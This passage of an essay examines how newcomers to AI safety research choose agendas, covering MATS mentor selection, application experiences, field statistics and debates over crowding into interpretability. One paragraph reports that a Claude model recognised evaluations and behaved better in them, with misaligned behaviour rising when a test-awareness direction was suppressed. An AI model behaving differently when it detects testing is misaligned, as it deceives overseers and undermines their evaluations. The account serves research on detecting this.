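The table of agendas on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website leaves many cells blank, and a blank doesn't mean zero. The funders cell for Control is blank, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the names listed for that agenda. The entry for Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides for a person to judge, lists six papers but leaves the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) blank.

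### Feasibility, supervision and fit

Someone who has read every field in an entry still doesn't know whether a small project is feasible. The entries leave out how much computing power a typical experiment needs, whether outsiders can use the same models, and which questions one person could answer in three months. Both example agendas might contain a question that one person could answer in that time, but to find it, a newcomer would have to read the papers closely or ask someone who has run similar experiments.

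An entry can't show whether anyone is free to supervise a newcomer. An agenda with two researchers may have a place for a student this year when one with 60 has none. *My overview of the AI alignment landscape*, which predates the shallow reviews, judged that senior researchers' time was much scarcer than junior researchers'. If that still holds, a high headcount could include many people who are looking for guidance themselves.

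Fit depends on the reader as much as on the agenda. "Engineering" could mean weeks of repairing training code or a few days of comparing models through a web service, and these suit different people. A newcomer can learn more about fit, including whether they would want to spend months on that kind of work, by trying to reproduce one small result from the outputs.

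## How do training programmes choose mentors, and how do applicants choose among them?

A mentored programme must find people who are free to supervise newcomers before it can offer places. MATS now does this for three cohorts a year. It selects established researchers as mentors, decides how many fellows each can take, and presents them to applicants as a list of streams.

The clearest public link between this work and a landscape review is a comment by Ryan Kidd of MATS, who called the 2023 shallow review great for planning the Summer 2024 programme. Kidd co-directs MATS and built the first version of its process for selecting mentors, so he was in a position to act on the review. By "planning" he may have meant looking for researchers to invite, checking which areas had no mentor, or just getting an overview before deciding by other means. He doesn't mention any agenda or mentor that MATS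 added because of the review, so the programme might have looked the same without it.

### The chain of trust

MATS later published a detailed account of how it chose mentors for Winter 2024–25, and the inputs it describes don't include a landscape review. MATS uses what it calls a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisers, advisers choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their own projects, with MATS involved at every stage. Its staff can't be experts in every branch of AI safety, so they pass each decision to people who know the subject better.

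That winter, 87 researchers applied to be mentors. Together they wanted about 223 fellows, and MATS expected to have 80 places. The selection went like this:

1. Staff listed about 100 possible advisers, cut the list to about 30 and invited them all. Twelve were available. They came from research nonprofits, safety teams at large AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers.
2. The advisers rated applicants from 1 to 10, mostly within their own areas of expertise. They could also recommend a number of fellows, state their confidence and declare a conflict of interest. At least three advisers rated every applicant except one, who had applied late.
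3. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average of 7 or more. It also took some between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because it suspected that its sample of advisers had biases. In areas it considered neglected, it paid special attention to the specialists' ratings.
4. Staff then set the number of fellows for each mentor, based on the advisers' ratings and recommendations. For returning mentors, they also used ratings from previous fellows and from MATS's research managers.

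Some decisions fell outside these rules. MATS accepted one researcher who came forward after it had expected to finalise the numbers, because they were very prominent in the field. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them. Staff moved those places to other mentors and drew on the waiting list, but still filled only 77 of the 80 places.

The advisers rated applicants rather than agendas, so a high score could mean that an adviser found the research exciting or that the applicant was known to be a good mentor. MATS also accepted some mentors who scored between 5 and 7 because their work differed from everyone else's. A newcomer therefore can't treat a mentor's place on the list as an endorsement of that mentor's agenda.

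The selection also changed the mix of research on offer, as MATS's figures by track show. "AI agency" here covers theoretical work on how ideal agents behave and interact, and how they can be aligned with each other.

| Track, Winter 2024–25 | Mentor applicants | Accepted mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
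| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 10 |

Interpretability drew the most mentor applicants, but MATS accepted only 7 of the 24, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control. MATS doesn't give a reason. The applications may have been weaker, or the advisers may have thought that the field already had enough of this work. A shortage of specialist advisers is an unlikely explanation, because half of the twelve advisers worked on interpretability. The accepted interpretability mentors received about 2.6 fellows each on average, compared with 2.2 in oversight and control and 1.3 in governance.

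More interpretability researchers than control researchers wanted to supervise, but someone who saw only the finished list could easily have concluded the opposite. A mentor list shows who has places to offer, which is what an applicant needs, but it is a poor guide to the field as a whole.

### The dispute over unnamed advisers

MATS at first described its advisers without naming them, listing the kinds of organisation they worked for and the number in each field. For example, six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and only one on agent foundations.

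A commenter on the account found these totals almost useless for judging the process, because an adviser's interest in AI control or past job at a large AI company is little evidence of good judgement. The commenter wanted MATS to be more specific or, ideally, to name the advisers, so that particular people would be accountable.

MATS replied that it had promised not to reveal the advisers' identities without their consent. It compared the arrangement to anonymous peer review, where reviewers can be honest without fear of reprisals, and argued that the integrity of such a process depends on its editors, in this case the MATS team and its main funders. The commenter suggested letting advisers opt in to being named, and added that anonymous review is fairly recent in science and doesn't have a great track record.

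MATS later named ten of the twelve advisers, including Neel Nanda and Buck Shlegeris; the other two had asked not to be named. It also named five advisers who joined for Summer 2025. This helps newcomers, who can read what these people have written and see which kinds of research they favour. Individual ratings are still private, so nobody outside MATS can tell how much any adviser affected the list.

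Advisers can also be mentors, as Nanda is. MATS ignores advisers' ratings of themselves and requires them to declare conflicts of interest. But advisers concentrate on their own fields, so they are still especially likely to rate the people whose work most resembles or competes with theirs. An organisation that wants expert opinions on a small field can hardly avoid this.

### More applicants, and a written list of agendas

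MATS had 115 would-be mentors for Summer 2025. Kidd later said on the podcast Into AI Safety that there were 275 for "summer", probably summer 2026. Thirty advisers reviewed them. MATS accepted roughly the top 10% outright, rejected the bottom 40%, and made its own decisions about everyone in between.

For returning mentors in the middle group, those decisions depended on ratings from previous fellows and staff. Among new mentors, MATS wanted a diverse set of research topics. Staff listed all the agendas they thought were topical and interesting enough to deserve a boost, added mentors who worked on them, and filled the remaining places on merit. Kidd compared this to placing perhaps 20 long-shot bets, which together could make up a large part of the programme.

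The figures are rough. Kidd said MATS had to reject about 80% of the 275, which would leave around 55 mentors, but MATS reports 100 for Summer 2026. The difference may be because some applications cover several mentors, such as a team at a company. The order of the steps matters more here than the exact figures, because about half of the accepted mentors came from the middle group, where staff had the most discretion.

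The list of agendas to boost is the most obvious place for a landscape review to affect what MATS offers. Anyone drawing up such a list needs to know which agendas exist and which lack mentors. The shallow review would help with the first, and Kidd had praised it as useful for planning. But Kidd didn't mention it when describing the list, and staff who talk to researchers every week have other ways of finding agendas. If they did use it, an agenda missing from the review would have been a little less likely to get a mentor, without applicants being able to tell.

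Kidd adopted a formal process because the original one seemed too arbitrary. In 2022, Kidd mostly chose mentors whose writing had been a personal influence, or who spent time at the same Berkeley office. The programme had 30 participants, and then funding for 60, so these choices could steer the field. Kidd worried about "massive founder effects", where the directions a young field emphasises early on can shape it for a long time. Under the formal process, advisers spread this influence among more people but didn't remove it.

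Funding has also influenced how MATS chooses mentors. Kidd described trying from the beginning to work out how Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made its decisions, and to build a better process for the same goals. MATS did this by assembling a committee of experts whom the foundation consulted or would have consulted. The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, saw this way of choosing mentors as a possible red flag. Kidd answered that the foundation's staff had discussed research areas with MATS more in the early days, but that MATS had chosen mentors without consulting the foundation for at least two and a half years.

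Even so, MATS and Open Philanthropy may be relying on many of the same experts. A newcomer who finds an agenda in the shallow review, sees Open Philanthropy among its funders, and then finds a MATS stream on it may therefore mistake the judgement of the same few people for two separate endorsements.

A researcher who isn't a MATS mentor may still be supervising newcomers elsewhere. Kidd estimated that at least 100 of the mentors MATS had turned away were good enough to supervise, and has been passing their names to other programmes for the last two or three years.

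### What applicants see

In Winter 2023–24, MATS candidates applied directly to a particular mentor, whose research agenda and questions they could read on the programme's website. Under the current process, applicants for Winter 2027 first chose one or more of seven tracks, and MATS assessed them centrally. Those who did well enough then applied to individual streams and ranked them. Mentors reviewed the applications, often with interviews or work tests, and ranked the applicants. A matching process used both sets of rankings to decide who received an offer.

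Tracks are much broader than the agendas in a review. The empirical track, the largest, is for people who run machine-learning experiments, and MATS defines it by that method "more than by any single research agenda". It includes interpretability, control, scalable oversight and several other areas. An applicant's choice of this track therefore gives some indication of how they want to work, but very little of which problem they want to work on.

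Applicants choose an agenda when they choose streams. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists more than 30 streams under the empirical track for Winter 2027 and six under theory, four of which also appear under empirical. Most streams are named after a person or an organisation, such as Victoria Krakovna, Redwood Research or LawZero, so a newcomer who doesn't recognise the names must open each description to learn what the work is.

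A landscape review could save some time at this point because it groups researchers by agenda. For example, the shallow review lists Joshua Engels, who has a stream in the winter programme, under weak-to-strong generalization, so a newcomer interested in that agenda would know to read that stream's description first.

The descriptions answer many of the practical questions that a review entry leaves open. They cover the research topics, the skills that applicants need and how often the mentor meets fellows. Many also explain who chooses the project, and the answers from MATS for Summer 2026 vary a lot:

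| Stream | Research | How fellows get a project |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | When people can justifiably trust AI | Mentor and fellow discuss topics and aim to settle on one by week 2 |
| AI control | Data poisoning by AI, and monitoring models' written reasoning | The mentor proposes several projects, and fellows can suggest others |
| Defensive cybersecurity | Realistic benchmarks | The mentors assign the direction, and fellows have freedom over tactics |
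| Alignment Research Center | Explaining how neural networks behave | Mentor and fellow decide, given the centre's goals and the fellow's preferences |
| "Megastream" | Many empirical areas | Researchers pitch projects, and fellows try some for about a week before stating preferences |

A fellow who accepts a place in the cybersecurity stream has more or less chosen a project. The megastream has many mentors and a single application, and fellows make most of the choice after they join. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations present projects at the start, so an applicant could join without knowing whether they will end up working on control or interpretability. Fellows can also try the work before committing to it, which they can't do by reading a stream description or a review.

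The descriptions lack criticism. Mentors want suitable people to apply, so they have little reason to include the best arguments against their own agendas. But MATS expects empirical fellows to be able to explain why their line of work would reduce serious risks. Someone preparing to do that could use the theory of change and the critiques in a review entry.

Streams also set their own questions for applicants. These usually need short answers, but some require a research proposal. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, Nanda asked applicants for one round to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. Nanda also listed recommended problems that applicants short of ideas could start from.

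### One applicant's nine streams

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a mathematics and computer science graduate's application for Autumn 2026. The applicant had published research in mathematics and automated planning but had no machine-learning experience to put on a résumé. They chose the empirical and theory tracks, and advise others to look at the streams before choosing tracks, because that choice determines which streams are available.

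After the first stage, applicants had about a week to take two tests and apply to the streams they wanted. This applicant chose nine and spent 20 to 25 hours answering 14 questions in about 4,500 words. Eight streams rejected them. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, was one of their top choices and accepted them after a 25-minute interview.

The applicant now thinks nine applications were too many and recommends three to five. The long list of streams made it tempting to apply to too many. The clearest mistake was applying to a stream at Meta without being very excited about its work, and writing around 1,000 words for its four questions.

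Applicants were most often asked to discuss a research direction that interested them, so they needed to bring ideas. The applicant suggests avoiding popular topics and follow-ups that a paper already proposes. A landscape review could help by showing applicants less familiar areas. But a week is a short time to read 80 pages, follow up useful links and write several proposals, so anyone who wants to use a review this way would do better to read it before applications open.

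The applicant spent a lot of time preparing for the interview by reading the interviewer's past papers, but the papers never came up. The applicant thought this was because researchers' interests change quickly. The shallow review is now a year old and has the same problem, so the mentor's current stream description is a better guide to what the mentor wants a fellow to do.

The applicant's account mentions no landscape review, but it doesn't give a full reading list either. The applicant describes their decisions almost entirely in terms of which streams to apply to, how excited they were about each, and how much time each would take.

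### Is the mentor list the real menu?

Fellows mostly choose among the agendas that mentors offer. Someone can decide from the shallow review that a particular agenda is the best in the field, but they normally can't work on it at MATS unless a mentor offers it. Fellows can also join a stream on a topic that no review has listed. MATS compares the process to applying to doctoral supervisors.

Applicants do not always have to choose from the list. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* has offered the option of applying with one's own research proposal, with a warning that this route is likely to be more selective. Some mentors also let fellows suggest projects. The fellow still needs a mentor willing to supervise the idea.

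The mentor list limits what fellows can choose but doesn't explain why they prefer one stream to another. An applicant might rank a control stream first because of a review, a course, a friend or the mentor's reputation. Reviews could therefore influence the rankings without anyone noticing.

MATS's own pages list 120 fellows and 100 mentors for the Summer 2026 programme, and its advice to applicants puts the usual acceptance rate at about 4–7%. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis dated 10 May that is not on MATS's own site, gives more detail on how the rankings turn out, but two of its pages give different figures for how many people reached the stage of applying to streams. The figure is 804 in *How many applicants made it to each stage?* and 1,059 in *Stream–applicant matching*. The analysis reports 126 offers among 2,203 applicants, or 5.7%, which is within MATS's range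 but is only a weak check on the analysis's other figures.

About three-quarters of applicants (1,683 of 2,203) selected the empirical track, which suggests that most were at least willing to run experiments on models. They may not have all wanted the same kind of research, because the track covers many agendas and applicants could select several tracks.

Of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 40 (37%) joined the stream they had ranked first, and 66 (61%) joined one of their top three. Another 18 joined a stream they hadn't ranked, often because they hadn't submitted a ranking.

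An agenda may have more fellows partly because it had more mentors, so a count of fellows by agenda is an imperfect measure of what newcomers prefer. A fellow may work on control because they wanted to, or because a control mentor was the one who ranked them highly. The advisers and MATS staff had already determined how many control places there were.

The mentor list also matters less for the roughly 95% of applicants MATS rejects. They may have spent 20 hours applying to streams and still have no supervisor. Kidd told Into AI Safety that MATS selects the people it can move fastest into leading research, rather than those who would gain the most from the programme. A newcomer still looking for a direction is probably less likely to get in, and has more use for a landscape review.

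### When programmes assign a review

MATS has given a landscape review to its fellows, but only after they had chosen their streams. Its Winter 2023–24 cohort could join weekly discussions on AI safety strategy, each with a reading list. MATS started these discussions because the previous summer's fellows were much better at planning their research than at explaining its theory of change. The week 5 list, on what AI companies and research groups were doing, included the 2022 overview by Thomas and Eli but not Leech's 2023 review. MATS advised fellows to skim the overview and keep it as a reference, called it the best of its kind despite its age, and suggested that they might write a newer one.

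By then, the fellows already had mentors, so the overview came too late to help them choose a stream. It could still help them understand how their work fitted into the field or decide what to do after the programme.

MATS ran the next version of the discussions over fewer weeks in Summer 2024, because fellows had struggled to find time for them later in the programme. It dropped the week on companies and research groups. Kidd had found the shallow review very useful for that same summer programme. The staff planning the programme apparently needed an overview of the field more than the fellows did, which makes sense, since each fellow needed only one project.

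Redwood Research, a nonprofit best known for its work on AI control, has used the 2025 shallow review in a similar way. It ran a strategy fellowship through Astra, another mentored programme, and published the readings as its *AI Futurism Reading List*. The review is optional reading in the second of four weeks, which is about how misaligned AI might take over. Fellows, who like those at MATS had already won their places, are advised to skim it in an hour. The review has around 800 links, so an hour allows less than five seconds for each, enough at most to get a sense of which agendas exist.

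### Project lists and courses

SPAR, which people can join remotely, is closer to MATS in how newcomers choose. Applicants answer questions about specific projects, and SPAR says that mentors apply their own criteria. Choosing a project is more specific than choosing a mentor, and much more specific than choosing an agenda. Newcomers get a clearer idea of the work they would do, but it is harder for them to tell whether a project belongs to a larger line of research that will continue after the project ends. SPAR also advises applicants to mention papers or topics that guide their interests. The shallow review is one place to find some, as long as applicants read the papers and not just the review's entries.

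Courses don't need to provide supervisors, so they can cover more of the field. BlueDot Impact runs one of the best-known introductory courses. An earlier version, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, lasted 12 weeks and covered "a range of technical AI alignment research agendas". Its scope was similar to that of a landscape review, but the organisers selected the agendas and arranged them for beginners.

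BlueDot Impact's current course, *Technical AI Safety*, is organised mainly by researchers' goals, with units on training safer models, detecting danger and understanding how AI works. In one part, learners choose whether to study safety testing at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. MIT AI Alignment, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a course with a session on active alignment agendas and careers. A landscape review would be a suitable reading for that session, though a teacher could also present a few agendas without one.

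Other courses mainly teach skills. MATS, for example, recommends ARENA to people who want to improve their technical abilities before applying. Someone who completes it will be better able to carry out projects in several areas, but will still have to choose an area.

A software engineer who took BlueDot's current course reported a larger effect than any of the shallow review's commenters did. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, the engineer wrote that the course had given them "at least a working map" of parts of the field they hadn't seriously explored before, and singled out the unit on mechanistic interpretability as the one that changed what they were working on. Such accounts, like praise for the reviews, probably come mostly from satisfied participants, but this engineer named both the material and the change in direction. The course spent a whole unit on the subject,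 while a review would have given it a short entry and some links.

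## Do newcomers crowd into the agendas that reviews list?

Newcomers could end up on the same few agendas for several reasons, some unrelated to reviews. Concentration means that a large share of people work on a few agendas, whatever the cause. Herding, one possible cause, means that people choose an agenda because others have chosen it or because it is prominent, rather than on their own assessment. A listing effect would occur if a review's listing of an agenda changed how many newcomers chose it. If 40 students each read the papers on one agenda and decide that it is the most promising, there is concentration without herding. If they all choose it because they are following an admired researcher, that is herding, but a review may have had no influence on their choice.

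The share of MATS fellows working on interpretability was large a few years ago and is much smaller now. It is harder to say whether the earlier fellows were herding, and none of the available figures isolates the effect of a review listing an agenda.

### Newcomers at MATS

The best figures on newcomers come from MATS. In Winter 2023–24, interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, made up 44% of fellows' research. It filled the whole first day of the closing symposium and made up 52% of the talks, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out the algorithms a network has learned, featured in 37% of the talks, and Rocket and colleagues considered it over-represented. They also worried that MATS could steer the field unintentionally, because it had about 60 fellows per round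 in a field of about 500 technical researchers. MATS then planned to change the mix of research.

| Share of MATS fellows' research | Winter 2023–24 | Summer 2024, as planned | Winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% | 23% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% | 31% |
| Evaluations | 18% | 17% | 22% |

The last column is calculated from the number of fellows on each track, for example 18 of 77 for interpretability. The 77 include eight governance fellows, and excluding them would raise interpretability's share to 26%, still far below 44%.

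Having fewer places for interpretability doesn't mean that fewer newcomers wanted to do it. When MATS set the 35% target, it also had data on the stated research interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 prospective mentors for its next two programmes, and interpretability was the most popular area in both groups. What applicants said they wanted to work on is a better guide to newcomers' preferences than the places they got. But the applicants weren't a neutral sample, because people who wanted to do interpretability had a good reason to apply to a programme known for it.

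That lead had probably gone by Summer 2026, when 604 people applied to interpretability streams, 627 to control and oversight, and 699 to capability evaluations. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, part of the unsigned analysis of that round, is the source of these figures. They leave out Neel Nanda's interpretability stream, which has its own selection process.

### The field they join

The wider field is less concentrated than MATS was in 2023–24. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 67 active technical organisations have a total of about 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs). The rows for interpretability add up to 122 FTEs (20%). Evaluations have 100 (17%), and agent foundations, the theoretical study of how agents reason and act, has 8 (1%).

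The author puts each organisation in a single category, which matters a lot for the large ones. The author counts all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs as interpretability, although Anthropic also has teams on control, evaluations and the character of its models. Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs all count as miscellaneous, despite its well-known interpretability team. Removing Anthropic would lower interpretability's share to 14%, and adding all of Google DeepMind would raise it to 25%. The headcounts come from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and the author calls the final figures an intuitive guess.

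*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Between 2020 and 2025, interpretability's share of safety papers fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, and agent foundations' share fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

Agent foundations stayed roughly the same size from 2020 to 2025, even though its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. It accounted for six of about 34 papers in 2020 and about eight of nearly 1,300 in 2025, as almost all the new work went elsewhere. Its researchers also publish a lot on forums, which conference data don't cover.

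By the same calculation, interpretability grew from about 19 papers to about 420, but its share fell. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts only mechanistic interpretability and finds 100 papers across three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth. A newcomer could therefore hear accurate reports that interpretability is growing rapidly, by number of papers, and that it is shrinking, by share.

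Interpretability is also too broad to count as one agenda. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, finds distinct approaches even within that branch. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* divides the area into 14 agendas with 202 papers in total, though some papers may be counted more than once. Sparse coding has 44 papers and reverse engineering has 33, but causal abstraction has 3, so someone working on it has few direct competitors even though the wider area is crowded.

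The counts are just as uneven elsewhere in the 2025 review. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) lists 57 papers that attack current models to see what they do, and 3 on whether AI agents can copy themselves. Shallow Review's *Theory* lists 10 on agent foundations. All these agendas appear in the review, so listing alone can't explain why one has 19 times as many papers as another. The 2025 edition came out after the papers were written, so it can't have caused the difference, though earlier editions could have had some influence.

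The agendas rank differently again by headcount. Arb Research estimates that more than 100 full-time equivalents work on safeguards (the filters and monitors around a deployed model) and even more on iterative alignment. Many of these people probably work for large AI companies. But interpretability was the favourite among MATS applicants, so newcomers do not simply go where most people already work.

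### Mentors, jobs and money

The number of places that mentors offer explains much of the concentration among fellows. In Winter 2023–24, Nanda took 10 of the 63 fellows, more than a third of those working on interpretability. Interpretability's share of fellows fell after MATS decided to reduce it, even though interpretability researchers were still the largest group applying to be mentors.

MATS couldn't expand other areas at will. It approached seven governance researchers for Summer 2023, and only one was interested. Before Summer 2024, it approached 25 and heard from seven more. It had at least four governance mentors that summer.

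The supply of mentors doesn't explain why so many applicants said they were interested in interpretability, unless they had adjusted their interests to the places on offer. It also doesn't explain why so many interpretability researchers wanted to mentor. Some of these researchers had been newcomers only a few years earlier, so they may have been drawn to the area for the same reasons as the fellows.

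Jobs at the large AI companies are another possible cause, which commenters on the retrospective debated. Akash, who works on AI policy, found it striking that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI topped a survey of fellows' career interests. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that most fellows were working on agendas whose leading teams were at those companies. In his account, the fellows wanted those jobs because of their research interests.

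Akash suspected that it worked in both directions, and that some people chose the companies' research because they wanted to work there. Akash also argued that fellows' interests depended on how MATS selected mentors and fellows. ERA, another fellowship, had chosen differently and was giving two-thirds of its places to governance and technical governance.

The survey doesn't show which came first. Fellows were already working on an agenda when they answered it, and the question was which organisations should come to a careers fair, not where they planned to work.

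As evidence about motives, Kidd reported that mentors had rated the median fellow 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk, and 85% of fellows 6 or higher. Another commenter objected that many of those mentors worked at the large companies or closely with them. Kidd then reported that 63% of fellows rated 5 or lower had a mentor at a large AI company, compared with 27% of those rated 6 or higher. Kidd thought these mentors were probably both stricter and more likely to have less committed fellows. The critic found the second explanation much more likely.

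This somewhat supports the idea that jobs attract people, but the group is small, since only 15% of fellows had a rating of 5 or lower. It also isn't specific to interpretability, because the companies hire for oversight, control and evaluations too, so a fellow who mainly wanted a job there had several agendas to choose from. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and acknowledged being biased, added that company safety teams are good places to learn and that some research needs access to the companies' models. Someone could therefore want such a job for the sake of the research.

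The evidence on funding is thinner. One commenter thought that funding had gone heavily towards research that large companies can do. Kidd said that alumni trying to start organisations had found it hard to raise funds. The Long-Term Future Fund supported 30 of the 42 fellows who applied to continue their projects, but these figures aren't broken down by agenda, so they don't show whether interpretability had an advantage. Funding could also affect newcomers' choices through mentors, since Rocket and colleagues say that MATS's budget depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about its mentors. Testing the funding explanation would require comparing successful and rejected grant applicants within each agenda.

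Kidd also raised the possibility that people crowd into the same jobs without copying each other. Two people may each compare a company job with an equally useful policy job and choose the company job for its better pay and conditions. Neither considers how many others are making the same choice, so the policy jobs go unfilled.

### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks newcomers drift from hard problems to easy ones. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares the field to a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth mostly assumes the field is doing this and tries to explain why.

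The main explanation is selection. Alice and Bob, two invented newcomers, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice works on getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when its outputs are misleading. She learns why this is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and switches to governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems and gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. If this happens across the field, most people end up on problems where progress is easy to see, even if nobody has copied anyone else.

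Wentworth's other explanation concerns how one person thinks. In his example, Carol starts on Alice's problem and realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check it, so they would never notice a failure. She sees no way to begin, goes back to something easier, and justifies the switch afterwards, often just because the people around her treat the easier work as useful. Relying on that reason is close to herding, because she substitutes other people's approval for her own assessment.

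Wentworth blames recruitment through university effective altruism groups, which mostly bring in undergraduates, and would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc.

The available data fit parts of this account. The number of conference papers on agent foundations, one of the more theoretical areas, hardly increased while the rest of safety research grew enormously. But it didn't decrease either, as it might have if people had been leaving the area faster than others joined. Some newcomers are willing to try theoretical work, since 687 of MATS's 2,203 applicants for Summer 2026 selected theory as a possible track. These data don't track individuals over time, so we can't use them to tell whether people like Alice give up more often than people like Bob.

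Interpretability doesn't fit the argument neatly. Fully reverse-engineering a large network is extremely hard, but a newcomer can find one circuit or feature in a few months and write a paper about it. People may therefore choose a hard agenda but work on an easy problem within it. Wentworth also accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, which is consistent with the selection model.

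The same preference for visible progress affects reviews. Arb Research says it tries to include early-stage work but mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems someone can already write a paper on. Newcomers also have good reasons to like those problems, since a paper helps them get their next position. At the end of the Winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% of fellows said their publication record was an obstacle to their careers. Listed agendas would therefore attract more newcomers than unlisted ones even if no newcomer read a review.

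### Did interpretability deserve so many people?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in 2023 that interpretability was getting too much attention, citing the number of junior researchers' projects devoted to it. Segerie wanted more people to consider neglected work, such as governance and coordination, and worried that interpretability reinforced the idea that people must build dangerous AIs first and make them safe afterwards. Many newcomers, however, may have chosen interpretability because they judged it, perhaps correctly, to be the best agenda.

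Richard Ngo disagreed strongly, calling interpretability the "clear best bet" for a more principled understanding of how deep learning works. Ngo thought it unreasonable to demand a detailed account of its uses in advance, since early researchers of electricity couldn't have given one either. But Ngo accepted that, given Segerie's numbers, people were probably overweighting interpretability.

An agenda can be the best in the field and still have too many newcomers, because the tenth person on a problem usually adds less than the first. Rocket and colleagues similarly described a mentor's value as depending on which others MATS had already chosen. A newcomer who asks only which agenda is best can therefore add to the crowding even if their judgement is sound.

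Personal taste may also explain why researchers choose the same agenda. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests that many researchers do curiosity-driven basic science because they find it appealing, and that the field has more of it than its value warrants. The team also thinks that safety researchers who like empirical science have tended to choose mechanistic interpretability. If so, people with similar interests could have chosen the same agenda independently.

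### DeepMind changes course

Google DeepMind's team published that post in December 2025 to explain why it had stopped aiming to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and tries the simplest methods first. It checks progress with a "proxy task", a stand-in for the real goal that researchers can measure on today's models. For example, a team might train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether other researchers can find it.

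The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding. It measured progress by how accurately the extracted features reproduced a model's internal activity, but later thought this measure had taught it little about whether the tool was useful. It had expected detectors built from these features to work better on unfamiliar data, and mostly they didn't. The tool was still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but the team decided this didn't justify the field's level of investment.

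In one of the post's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in some of Anthropic's tests because it had become good at recognising tests and behaved accordingly. When researchers subtracted a direction in the model's internal activity associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and years of work on sparse autoencoders had not produced anything better for this purpose.

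The change is good evidence that a leading team no longer thought the earlier approach was the best use of its time. It is weaker evidence that newcomers had been herding, because many people can independently choose the same reasonable approach and have it fail. The Google DeepMind team finds it "pretty hard to tell" whether full reverse-engineering was ever overcrowded, because it isn't sure how much of the field's work pursued that goal in practice. The team still regards full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and can't rule out that it would work with more time.

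The most direct accusation of herding came from a commenter on the post, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems. The commenter blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability team, and called the outcome entirely foreseeable. The accusation carries some weight because the commenter was sceptical before the team changed its mind. But the commenter gives no evidence of why individual researchers chose the agenda. Supporting the accusation would require evidence that people joined because of Olah's standing, and would not have joined if the same papers had carried another name.

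Others thought the new approach was the mistake. Ngo argued that asking how each project will reduce risk steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind many important discoveries. David Bau, who leads an academic interpretability group, also defended curiosity in a response. A newcomer who dropped basic interpretability just because Google DeepMind had done so would also be herding.

### What the change meant for people already on the agenda

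Nobody appears to have tracked what happened to the newcomers who followed the earlier agenda. A MATS fellow who began mechanistic interpretability in January 2024 had nearly two years before the team explained its change of direction. That was long enough to finish and publish a project, and perhaps to get a job. Someone who began a doctorate on the subject at the same time would normally have been only partway through.

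Google DeepMind is optimistic that interpretability researchers' skills will transfer to the new approach, because they already know how to work with a model's internal activity, investigate odd behaviour in depth and test competing explanations. The post also describes MATS projects that the team supervised. In one, two fellows used sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up, and found features that seemed to track whether a model recognised a person or place. Changing these features could make a model invent answers or refuse questions it could answer. The team still values that work, mostly as evidence that sparse autoencoders can uncover unexpected things.

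People who had specialised in making sparse autoencoders more accurate probably lost more, because the team no longer considers accuracy alone a useful goal. They would keep their programming skills and any papers, but might need a new research question. The team could also change direction more easily than most people because it has salaries, computing power and access to Google's own models. A student may depend on a supervisor who still prefers the earlier approach.

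The team advises interpretability researchers to spend a few days trying simple methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, before building anything complicated. In its own exploratory projects, the team aims to learn within about two weeks whether a direction is working. It often suggests that less experienced researchers start with a tentative proxy task and change it as they learn. Many of the simple methods also need less computing power, which helps people outside the large companies.

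The post could create a new crowd. It calls on other researchers to join the pragmatic approach and describes it as neglected, which will stop being true if enough of them do. The team warns that a viral finding will give many people the same idea at once and recommends less explored settings, but the warning also applies to the post itself.

### How to test for a listing effect

Pragmatic interpretability shows why this effect is hard to isolate. Google DeepMind's post on the agenda and the shallow review's entry on it came out within a few weeks of each other. If more newcomers took up the agenda in 2026, they might have been responding to the review, the post, or the new kinds of model behaviour that prompted both.

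A better comparison would use agendas that appeared in one edition and were missing from the next. A researcher would count the newcomers who joined them in the year before and the year after the omission, and do the same for similar agendas that stayed in. Newcomers could be people publishing their first safety paper, or applicants who name the agenda in an application. The estimate would be:

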